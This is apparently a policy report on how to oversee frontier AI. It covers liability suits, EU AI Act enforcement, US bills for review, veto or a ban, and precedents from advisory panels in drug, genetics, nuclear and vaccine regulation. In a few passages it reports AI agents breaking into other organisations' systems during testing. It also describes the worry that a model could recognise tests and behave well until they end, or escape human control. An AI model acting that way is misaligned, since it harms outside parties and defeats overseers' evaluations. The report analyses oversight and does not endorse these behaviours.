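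The states have reason to think that such cases can succeed. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the new suits. The suits also mention "cyberhacking agents" (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026), but they mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. A state can show a court a conversation and an injured user, but it would find it much harder to build a case on a dangerous ability that nobody had yet misused.

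Injured people can also bring their own product liability suits, and dozens have sued OpenAI. They normally have to prove that a defect or carelessness caused the injury, which is difficult when a model's behaviour is hard to explain and a user's own choices played a part. In *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, the Institute for Law & AI recommends strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. It also recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses and larger punitive damages to deal with catastrophes that no insurer could cover. These proposals imply that current liability law is too weak, but legislators could adopt all of them without creating a new regulator.

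### The European Union

The European Commission, an existing body, enforces the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says companies must evaluate such models before placing them on the EU market. However, they don't need the Commission's approval to release them.

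Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It normally begins by requesting information. If the answers are inadequate, or it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, with outside experts if it wishes. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how evaluations work and how companies can defend themselves.

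The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported the Commission's first requests for information in early September. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents after the summer's hacking incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

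Those investigations may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market, because both companies' incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the incidents are outside the Commission's powers. Bloomberg's sources described another reading, in which the incidents could show that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. This reading has some support in one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the legal rules), under which providers are expected to manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle. But a recital cannot override an exemption in the rules.

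The duty to report serious incidents has a similar weakness. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the break-in at Hugging Face might not meet the Act's general definition of a serious incident, because "property" there seems to mean physical objects. The Commission has tried to work round the problem in its guidelines for AI models.

### Acting before harm occurs

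Critics object that most of these powers apply only after harm has occurred. That is largely true of product liability and the state lawsuits, but less true of the FTC, which can act on likely injury, or of the June export order, which followed a warning about what users could do with the models. A harder problem is that the law may require too little of developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that even after California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws, no law "requires that a developer's safety practices adequately address the risks". An agency can punish a company for misleading customers about its safeguards, but may have no rule to apply if the company describes weak safeguards honestly. A company's internal use of its models is even harder to regulate, since it may involve no customer, export or product on the market.

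Supporters reply that companies change their behaviour to avoid lawsuits and orders, so the law can prevent harm without anyone invoking it. On 26 June, two weeks after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, which had requested this but not ordered it. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight, which very likely made the request harder to refuse. In August, two months after Florida's suit and the news of a multistate investigation, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with tighter safeguards and parental controls. The timing fits deterrence, though bad publicity or pressure from parents could have had the same effect. Anthropic has warned investors that the FTC inquiry might lead it to change how it designs its models, but that warning describes only a possible change.

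Deterrence also failed when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems, even though liability law and the FTC's powers were in force at the time. A company can't be deterred from something it doesn't know it is doing, and Anthropic found its incidents only when it went back through its records.

Company records would be the best evidence of whether liability deters developers. The FTC and the states may obtain emails and minutes showing why OpenAI or Anthropic delayed a release or paid for a safeguard. If lawyers' warnings changed those decisions before any investigation began, the threat of liability is affecting what developers do. Comparing kinds of harm would also help. If developers have improved protections for teenagers, whose parents can sue, much faster than the security of their internal tests, then liability is leading them to focus on preventing the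 harms that reach court.

Courts will have to decide whether the powers extend far enough. If they rule that remote access to a model is an export, Commerce would have a lasting way to block releases. If they rule that it isn't, Commerce would lose the strongest power that a US agency has yet used on a frontier model. In Europe, a fine over the summer's incidents, if upheld on appeal, would show that the AI Act covers testing. An FTC settlement that set rules for how developers contain models during tests would do something similar in the United States, while one limited to advertising and privacy would leave testing uncovered. Timing also matters, because a company may release several more models before any of these cases ends.

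## The view that only a new body with power to block, or a halt, would do

Some lawmakers and advocacy groups, and at least one head of an AI company, think that neither the companies nor existing agencies can oversee frontier AI. They want an outside body that can stop a company before it trains or releases a dangerous model. Others want the most advanced development to stop altogether.

### The case for an outside veto

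A safety promise is harder for a company to keep when a competitor is about to release a better model and the company's own model has a fault that would take months to fix. The company has a strong incentive to call the fault minor, and no adviser or fellow member of a voluntary pact can overrule it. If OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings, as the New York Times reported, that was a failure of this kind.

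Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups made a similar case in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). They asked for compulsory independent audits and for safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pointed to the summer's hacking incidents and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

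Companies have sometimes delayed or paused training without being ordered to. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September. But each company decided for itself when to start again, and a more reckless competitor would not have had to pause.

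The usefulness of a veto depends on when it applies. A power to block releases would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, which happened during training and testing. It would still help against misuse by customers, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

The government already reviews some models before release, but only if their developers agree. Executive Order 14409 lets companies submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats complained that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The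 Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic in June showed that officials could take a model off the market without publishing a standard or consulting another agency. A statute could therefore protect developers too, by setting a deadline, a test and a right of appeal.

### The main proposals

The idea predates the summer's incidents. In 2024, senators including Mitt Romney and Maggie Hassan proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, which would review frontier models much as the government reviews foreign investments (the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The proposals now under discussion differ mainly in whether the reviewer can refuse approval.

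| Proposal | Who reviews | What triggers review | Time | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's two bills | National Security Agency (July); AI Safety Board (September) | A planned release | 21 days (July); 45 days (September) | July bill: fines of at least $100,000 a day for withholding a model, but no veto |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Training that uses more than 10²⁶ operations | No fixed period | No release without taking part; fines of at least $1 million a day |
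| Senate negotiators' draft | Disputed | The most advanced capabilities | Not settled | Government can block a release; the company can go to court |
| Amodei's plan | An agency, with licensed testers | Training, internal use or release | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Government can block a release or a training run |
| Sanders–Casar ban | A new federal department | Advanced AI development | A pause until rules exist | No release without approval; up to 20 years in prison for violations |

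Warner's July bill would give the government information but little authority. A developer would have to register its model and give the National Security Agency the weights three weeks before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. King & Spalding's lawyers note that the company would not need approval or have to fix anything. After the three weeks, it could release a model even if the agency thought it dangerous, though officials could still warn the public or try another power, such as an export order. The September bill, which a Republican senator blocked, would give reviewers at an AI Safety Board 45 days. OpenAI's own engineers needed longer than that to understand the summer's break-ins.

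The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has much larger fines. It would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But it would ban release only if a developer refused to take part, not if a model did badly in the tests. Congress would have to decide later whether anyone should be able to block a model because of its results.

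The draft bill by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar includes a power to block, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. This would fill a gap in current law, which lets a company carry on with weak safeguards if it describes them honestly. Before their talks stalled in September, the negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. If developers ran the tests themselves, the government would depend on their evidence when deciding whether to block their models.

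The draft would also override state AI laws. Developers would then have one set of rules instead of several, but states could no longer act if the federal reviewer proved weak. The groups that wrote to the Senate's leaders wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

A law must also define which models it covers. Hawley and Blumenthal use the number of arithmetic operations in training. This rule is easy to apply early because a company can estimate the number before training starts, but better training methods can produce a more dangerous model with fewer operations. Warner's July bill instead covers models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to national security", the economy, or public health or safety (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). This is closer to what legislators care about, but someone has to test a model to learn whether the law applies to it, and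 the developer will usually be the first to do so.

In the U.S. House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan chose disclosure over a general veto. Their *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a public register of large frontier developers and give them 72 hours to report serious incidents, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the bill, concludes that the government would "see a lot, but still only act on large events". This approach is reasonable only if dangers usually give some warning first.

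Two further proposals deal with whether a stop order would work. Senator John Kennedy wants developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have a similar bill. Such a mechanism would help stop models running on the developer's own computers, but probably not a stolen copy.

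### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for steadily stronger rules. In June he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole.

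Developers would have to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, because a model can go wrong or be stolen before any customer sees it. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would then examine it. Evaluators embedded at the developer would have the same access as employees, much like the examiners who work inside large banks. The government could block a training run as well as a release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this "something close to a license to train".

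Amodei had considered controlling the pace of frontier development by limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. He now prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Blocking models this way rewards companies for improving their safeguards, whereas a limit on computing slows careful and careless developers equally. However, blocking depends much more on the quality of the tests, since a model that hides an ability or is tested badly could be wrongly judged to be below the threshold.

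The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with less and less human help. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, which would give evaluators time to answer questions about the stronger model first. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. The difference fits Amodei's argument that a company acting alone falls further behind its competitors each day it waits.

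OpenAI's leaders published their proposal for capability limits on the same day. They proposed no government role and no enforcement, so a company that disagreed could ignore the limits. Amodei wants an agency that can stop such a company.

### A commission first

Congress may need help choosing among these designs. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), Zoë Baird, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress and a former adviser to the Commerce Secretary, proposes a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Its members would be congressional committee leaders, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public and of business, including AI developers.

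The commission would answer four questions. What should the federal government do, and what abilities does it need to build? What are AI developers and users responsible for, and how should the law enforce those duties? How should information pass between companies, agencies and allies? Which international agreements, including with China, are most urgent? Baird would require embedded reviewers and a government safety review without waiting for the answers.

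She cites two precedents. After the Cold War, some members of Congress argued that the CIA had lost its purpose. The Aspin–Brown Commission recommended keeping the agency and redirecting intelligence work towards newer threats, such as international terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the Markle Foundation, which Baird then ran, convened a private task force on sharing intelligence. The task force produced a blueprint in six months, and the official 9/11 Commission later adopted many of its ideas.

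These cases support Baird's claim that commissions can develop good proposals, but they give weaker support to her timetable. Congress created the Aspin–Brown Commission in October 1994, and it reported in March 1996. The 9/11 Commission took about 20 months. Only the private task force finished in six months. Good advice doesn't ensure action. The political scientist Amy Zegart counted 340 recommendations for intelligence reform from a dozen major studies between 1991 and the attacks, and found that 268 led to no action. A major reform law followed within five months of the 9/11 Commission's report, but that commission was responding to attacks that had killed nearly 3,000 people. Warner told the Associated Press that Congress does nothing "until we have a holy heck moment", but advocates of early AI legislation want laws in place before a disaster of that kind.

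A commission might still be worth having. It could settle technical disputes that have little to do with party politics, such as how to define a covered model. Legislators who had spent six months on the problem would also be better able to defend a bill. However, a commission could give Congress a respectable reason to put off a vote.

### The case for a halt

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar doubt that it is safe to rely on reviews as models become more powerful. Their bill would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules. Sanders warned of a system that "could act independently of human control" in an interview with Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

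One reason to think that no supervisor could keep up is that a review by people takes weeks or months, while AI is shortening the time needed to build the next model. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that within four years models went from struggling with a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He is arguing for faster lawmaking, but people who think lawmaking cannot keep up could use the same comparison.

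Reviewers can also test only for dangers they have thought of, and a model more capable than its examiners might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. With most products, an inspector's mistake does limited harm and the next inspection can correct it, but a mistake that let a model escape human control might be impossible to correct. Some people inside the companies share this fear. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". His statement doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree.

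A ban would need supervisors too. Under Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. If no agency could understand such systems well enough to license them, the department may also be unable to recognise which ones to forbid. Supporters can answer that finding a huge training run is easier than judging the model it produces, because the run needs vast numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. That answer works for now, but it will weaken if developers learn to build equally capable models with much less computing.

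The definition is also a problem because it covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". AI already does so in many fields, and *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), in the magazine Reason, argued that existing products would become illegal. The bill's other test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to what Sanders fears but very hard to measure. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. That would bring him closer to Amodei, who wants to slow the same process but considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

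### Whether licensing favours the leading companies

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He argues that expensive reviews favor companies that can already afford lawyers, testers and delays, and keep newcomers out. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

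Baird writes that industries "do not typically lobby for their own regulation", but the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors away. So AI executives' requests for rules do not prove that the rules are good. Trump's complaint is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. In a post that Solender cites, he asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules might hurt both the leading companies and their smaller rivals, but they can't bankrupt the leaders and also secure their dominance.

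Supporters reply that the bills leave small companies alone. The Senate draft would apply at first to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and other bills exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether these exemptions spare them the costs of compliance. A newcomer would also face the full rules just as it became a serious rival. A regulator could reduce that problem by charging fees proportional to revenue and publishing its tests, so that a new company knew what it had to pass.

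A leading company might also use its influence to make the veto too weak. In October Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when there is an imminent, catastrophic risk, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Critics said it let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. Amodei's November plan goes much further, since it would let the government stop a training run even without imminent danger. Legislators can test Sacks's charge by checking whether the final text keeps the parts that would restrict Anthropic most, such as the government's power to stop the company's training runs.

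### Reviewers, delay and rivals abroad

Even an honest regulator would need people who could judge a frontier model, and most of them work for AI companies at salaries that governments don't pay. Baird notes that the Commerce Department's testing centre belongs to an agency that builds consensus on standards and does not regulate. An early version of the House bill would have provided $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts, according to Roll Call. It would also have used private auditors licensed by the centre. Some in the industry objected to the audits and to sharing their data (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Licensed auditors could be ready sooner than a new agency, but they might come to depend on their clients. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the licensed auditors were still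 independent.

A regulator with too few experts would have to approve models it didn't understand or hold up models that were safe. Delay could keep a model that finds software flaws from the people who fix them as well as the people who exploit them, and drug researchers could lose months of useful work. One remedy is to let selected users have a model while the review continues, as Commerce did with Mythos 5 in June. Supporters add that a compulsory wait is fairer than a voluntary one because every US competitor must observe it.

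Foreign competitors could keep developing AI during a US review or halt. Trump wrote in September that China's president, Xi Jinping, had announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". A US law could cover foreign models sold in the United States, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from training one. Amodei would keep export controls on advanced chips while seeking a safety agreement with China, and he welcomed a hotline that the two governments are setting up to report incidents. Baird argues that China has its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI. Sanders and Casar would make an international ban official US policy. The case for a ban depends on international agreement far more than the case for a review does.

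How much ground the United States would lose depends on which activity has to wait. If a company can work on its next model while reviewers examine the finished one, a 45-day review delays every release by about 45 days, but the delay does not grow. Under Amodei's speed limit, delays could add up, because each generation would wait before helping to build the next. Over four generations, waits of 60 to 90 days could total eight months to a year, though developers would keep working with older models in the meantime. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and calls even six weeks a substantial delay.

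## How far advisory panels have shaped decisions on drugs, vaccines, genetics and nuclear power

An agency with the power to block AI models would probably want advice from outside experts, as the agencies that license drugs and nuclear reactors do. Those agencies can reject their panels' advice, but they usually follow it. The advice influences their decisions more in some fields than in others.

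### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug or medical device. It can ask a panel of outside experts to review the evidence, normally in public, and vote on questions the agency has written. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with what the FDA then did. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that 271 of these meetings concerned new products, 78 new uses for existing ones, and 27 safety measures such as a new warning or a withdrawal.

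The FDA departed from the panel's advice in 83 decisions, or 22% of cases. It was stricter than the panel in 62 of them and more lenient in 21. The agency had more chances to be stricter because panels vote yes far more often than no. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) gives similar rates for the two kinds of disagreement: the FDA was stricter after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones. Of 48 new products that the FDA held back despite a favourable vote, 29 later won approval.

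Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that by November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 88% of the votes that panels cast on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021. It had approved 97% of the new drugs that panels supported and a third of those they opposed. The median approval came 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New evidence may have arrived in the meantime, so a late approval doesn't always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers.

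Like the FBI board's 96%, these agreement rates probably overstate the panels' influence. The panel and the agency read the same trial results, and Daval and colleagues add that advisers may simply be predicting what the FDA was going to do. The FDA could also assemble a favourable panel, because temporary members fill about half the seats. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* compared temporary and permanent members at 88 meetings. The temporary members' advice matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' 80.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

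The FDA disagreed with its panels more often when the panel was divided. It may give a narrow majority less weight, or a divided panel may be a sign of a hard case, on which any two groups of experts might differ. Cases in which a panel changed its position are more informative about its influence. Daval and colleagues found six drugs that a panel first opposed and later supported, and the FDA approved each of them after the second vote. But new data could have persuaded the panel and the agency separately.

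Knowing what officials thought before a panel voted helps in judging its influence. Senior FDA reviewers favoured aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, before a panel voted almost unanimously against it in November 2020. The FDA still approved it the following June, but on different grounds. At the meeting, officials had said they were not relying on the drug's effect on amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. They then approved it on that basis, under a faster procedure that required another trial. A simple count of how often the agency follows its panels would miss this change. Three advisers resigned, Medicare restricted coverage mostly to patients in studies, and the manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024. The panel's vote very probably made the drug harder to defend.

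The FDA can also avoid an unwelcome vote by not convening a panel. A 2007 law required it to send each drug with a new active ingredient to a panel or explain in writing why it had not. But the share of newly approved drugs that a panel had reviewed fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021, according to RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval*. In 2021 a panel declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and the FDA authorised it a few months later without consulting the panel again. The high rates of agreement between the FDA and its panels therefore cover only the questions that the agency chose to put to them.

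### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In genetics, scientists asked for an advisory panel before any regulator proposed one. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might spread disease. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. The NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their safeguards to the estimated risk. The committee first met the day after the conference ended.

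The committee helped turn that principle into detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, assigned types of experiment to each, and banned the most dangerous experiments. They weren't law, but the NIH made compliance a condition of its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a genetic treatment on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he lost some of his NIH funding as a result.

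Funding conditions made the committee's advice binding without an act of Congress, but only on laboratories that took the money. Private companies could choose whether to comply, and many did. A few cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory within their limits. Congress considered several bills to cover the whole country but passed none. Compliance became easier within a few years, because the experiments seemed less dangerous than scientists had feared and the NIH began to relax the rules. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether researchers would have accepted strict limits for decades.

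The committee's influence shrank once another agency had the final decision. In 1995 it reviewed a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania and wanted the researchers to put an engineered virus into the patients' general bloodstream instead of sending it straight to the liver. The FDA, which also had to approve the trial, worried that the virus might reach reproductive cells and had the researchers return to the original route, but nobody told the committee. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in the trial in 1999, though it isn't known whether the other route would have saved him. By then the NIH had given up its power to approve individual trials, and the committee could only discuss the more novel ones in public.

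### Nuclear reactors

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards owes its legal status to the government once having overridden it in secret. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) describes how a group of utilities applied in 1956 to build a new type of reactor in Michigan. The panel told the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run without endangering the public. The commission voted three to one to let construction begin, on condition that the applicants resolve the problems before operating the plant. It refused to show the panel's report to Michigan's governor and would show it to Congress only in confidence.

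Congress responded in 1957 with a law requiring the panel to review every application to build or operate a commercial reactor and to publish its reports, apart from classified material. Today the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draft a safety evaluation, which the panel of up to 15 part-time experts then reviews. If the panel recommends changes, the staff must publish a reply saying what they will change or why they won't. The commissioners settle any disagreement.

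Some of the panel's effects are easy to trace because a design changed after it objected. In 1959 it would not accept a new type of reactor at Piqua, Ohio, without stronger containment, and the applicant agreed to add it. In 1964 it warned that an accident could eject a control rod, which slows the nuclear reaction, and manufacturers changed the design of large reactors. The panel itself reported that the NRC would fully adopt about 85% of its recommendations from the 2023 fiscal year and partly adopt the rest, but the design changes are better evidence of its influence. In many reviews the panel has nothing to add. It recommended action on only one of the six early permits for reactor sites that the NRC has issued since 2000.

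Critics say the panel's reviews are slow and mostly repeat the staff's work. Bowen and colleagues, one of whom used to chair the NRC, found that for eight combined licences to build and operate reactors, the panel's review took an average of 2.5 months out of 85. For two recent construction permits, it took about 11% of the total time. These figures leave out the time that staff and applicants spent preparing for the panel. Trade secrets have also been manageable. Over four recent years, the panel completely closed only 7% of its meetings, and another 38% had an open session followed by a closed one.

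The 1957 law still protects the panel, because only Congress can abolish its compulsory reviews. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the panel's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires (White House, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected in Government Executive (2025) that the panel would lose members it had added to deal with new reactor designs.

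Some legislators have proposed a bill under which the nuclear advisory panel would review only the applications that the NRC refers to it. The Office of Rep. Harshbarger's *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* argues that the current review requirement dates from a time when regulators had little expertise of their own. Bowen and colleagues agree that some reviews are unnecessary but would let the panel decide which ones to skip. They point out that Trump has dismissed an NRC commissioner without giving a cause, so the remaining commissioners might hesitate to send the panel an application that the White House favoured.

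### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. The CDC can reject the advice, but federal law ties insurance coverage to the recommendations the CDC adopts.

On 9 June 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory panel, citing conflicts of interest. He began appointing replacements two days later. Over the next six months the new panel recommended removing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, from flu vaccines. It also voted to leave the decision on COVID-19 vaccination to patients and their doctors, and to do the same for the hepatitis B vaccine in newborns whose mothers had tested negative for the virus. The CDC adopted all three recommendations. That is perfect agreement by the measure researchers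 apply to the FDA, but it is weak evidence of the panel's independent influence because Kennedy had picked its members.

Officials also changed vaccine policy without consulting either panel. In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy told the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026, after he had appointed new members, the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11.

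The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy concluded in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that they would probably win. His order suspended 13 appointments, the three votes and the January schedule until the case is decided. Murphy found that only 6 of the 15 members then serving seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines, according to AJMC (2026). The panel therefore probably failed the "fairly balanced" test in the Federal Advisory Committee Act. He suspended the January schedule because the CDC could not rewrite it without the panel, since Congress had tied coverage to the panel's recommendations, according to Medical Economics' *America's vaccine policy on center stage again as court rules against RFK* (2026).

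The government appealed only the part of the order that blocked the appointments. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, wrote for the government that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". BioWorld (2026) pointed out that Kennedy could have appointed qualified replacements instead. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge said it was hard to tell what harm the block was meant to address, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*. The law had stopped officials from relying on an unbalanced panel, but there was still no working panel by then. The panel had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings, and the 17 dismissed experts had not returned.

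Making a panel's advice binding would not necessarily protect the panel. Murphy's *Scheduling Order* (2026) compares the US Preventive Services Task Force, which makes recommendations on preventive healthcare, to the vaccine committee. The task force stopped being an advisory committee in 2010, when Congress made its recommendations binding. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025), which Murphy cited, the Supreme Court held that the health secretary can dismiss the task force's members at will and review its recommendations before they take effect. Under the US Constitution, people who exercise that much power must answer to someone the president appoints.

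### When officials follow advice

| Panel | Who could act on its advice | Did they have to consult it? | What did the public see? | What protected the panel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug panels | The FDA, by refusing approval | No, but the FDA had to explain why not for new drugs | Votes and minutes | Little, since the FDA chose when to call a meeting |
| Recombinant DNA committee | The NIH, by withholding grants | Yes, for some experiments | Meetings and minutes | Little, since the NIH could change its role |
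| Reactor safeguards committee | The NRC, by refusing a licence | Yes, since 1957 | Reports and staff replies | An act of Congress |
| Vaccine committee | The CDC, whose recommendations affect insurance | In effect, according to the March 2026 ruling | Meetings and votes | The rule on balanced membership |

In all four fields, officials already had the power to act on the advice. That seems to be the most important condition for shaping decisions, since the recombinant DNA committee lost influence over gene therapy when the final decision passed to another agency. Requiring officials to consult the panel also matters. The reactor panel still reviews every new plant, while the FDA sends far fewer drugs to its panels than it used to.

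Advice is harder to ignore when it is published. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission could keep its panel's doubts about the Michigan reactor from the public, but the NRC's staff now have to answer such doubts in print. The evidence on dismissal comes mainly from the vaccine committee, and none of the four panels gives its members strong protection against it. The reactor panel's statute protects its existence and duties more than its individual members.

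Frontier AI in the United States lacks most of these conditions. No agency has a clear general power to refuse a model, and the legal basis for the Commerce Department's export order of June 2026 was doubtful. No federal law requires a company or an agency to consult experts before training or releasing a model. Under the Accord, auditors report to the company's board and need not publish anything. Federal AI panels such as PCAST, the president's science advisers, must meet in public, but the president can replace their members at any time. The NIH's method would be hard to copy because private investors, not the government, pay for frontier models. In the European Union, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, so advice to it could have more effect.

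### Drug trials and AI tests

Drug panels may be too favourable a comparison for AI oversight. Before a large drug trial begins, the company and the FDA usually agree on what it will measure, such as how long patients survive. A panel can then ask whether the drug met that standard. AI developers have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe to release, and a model may behave differently in use than it did in testing.

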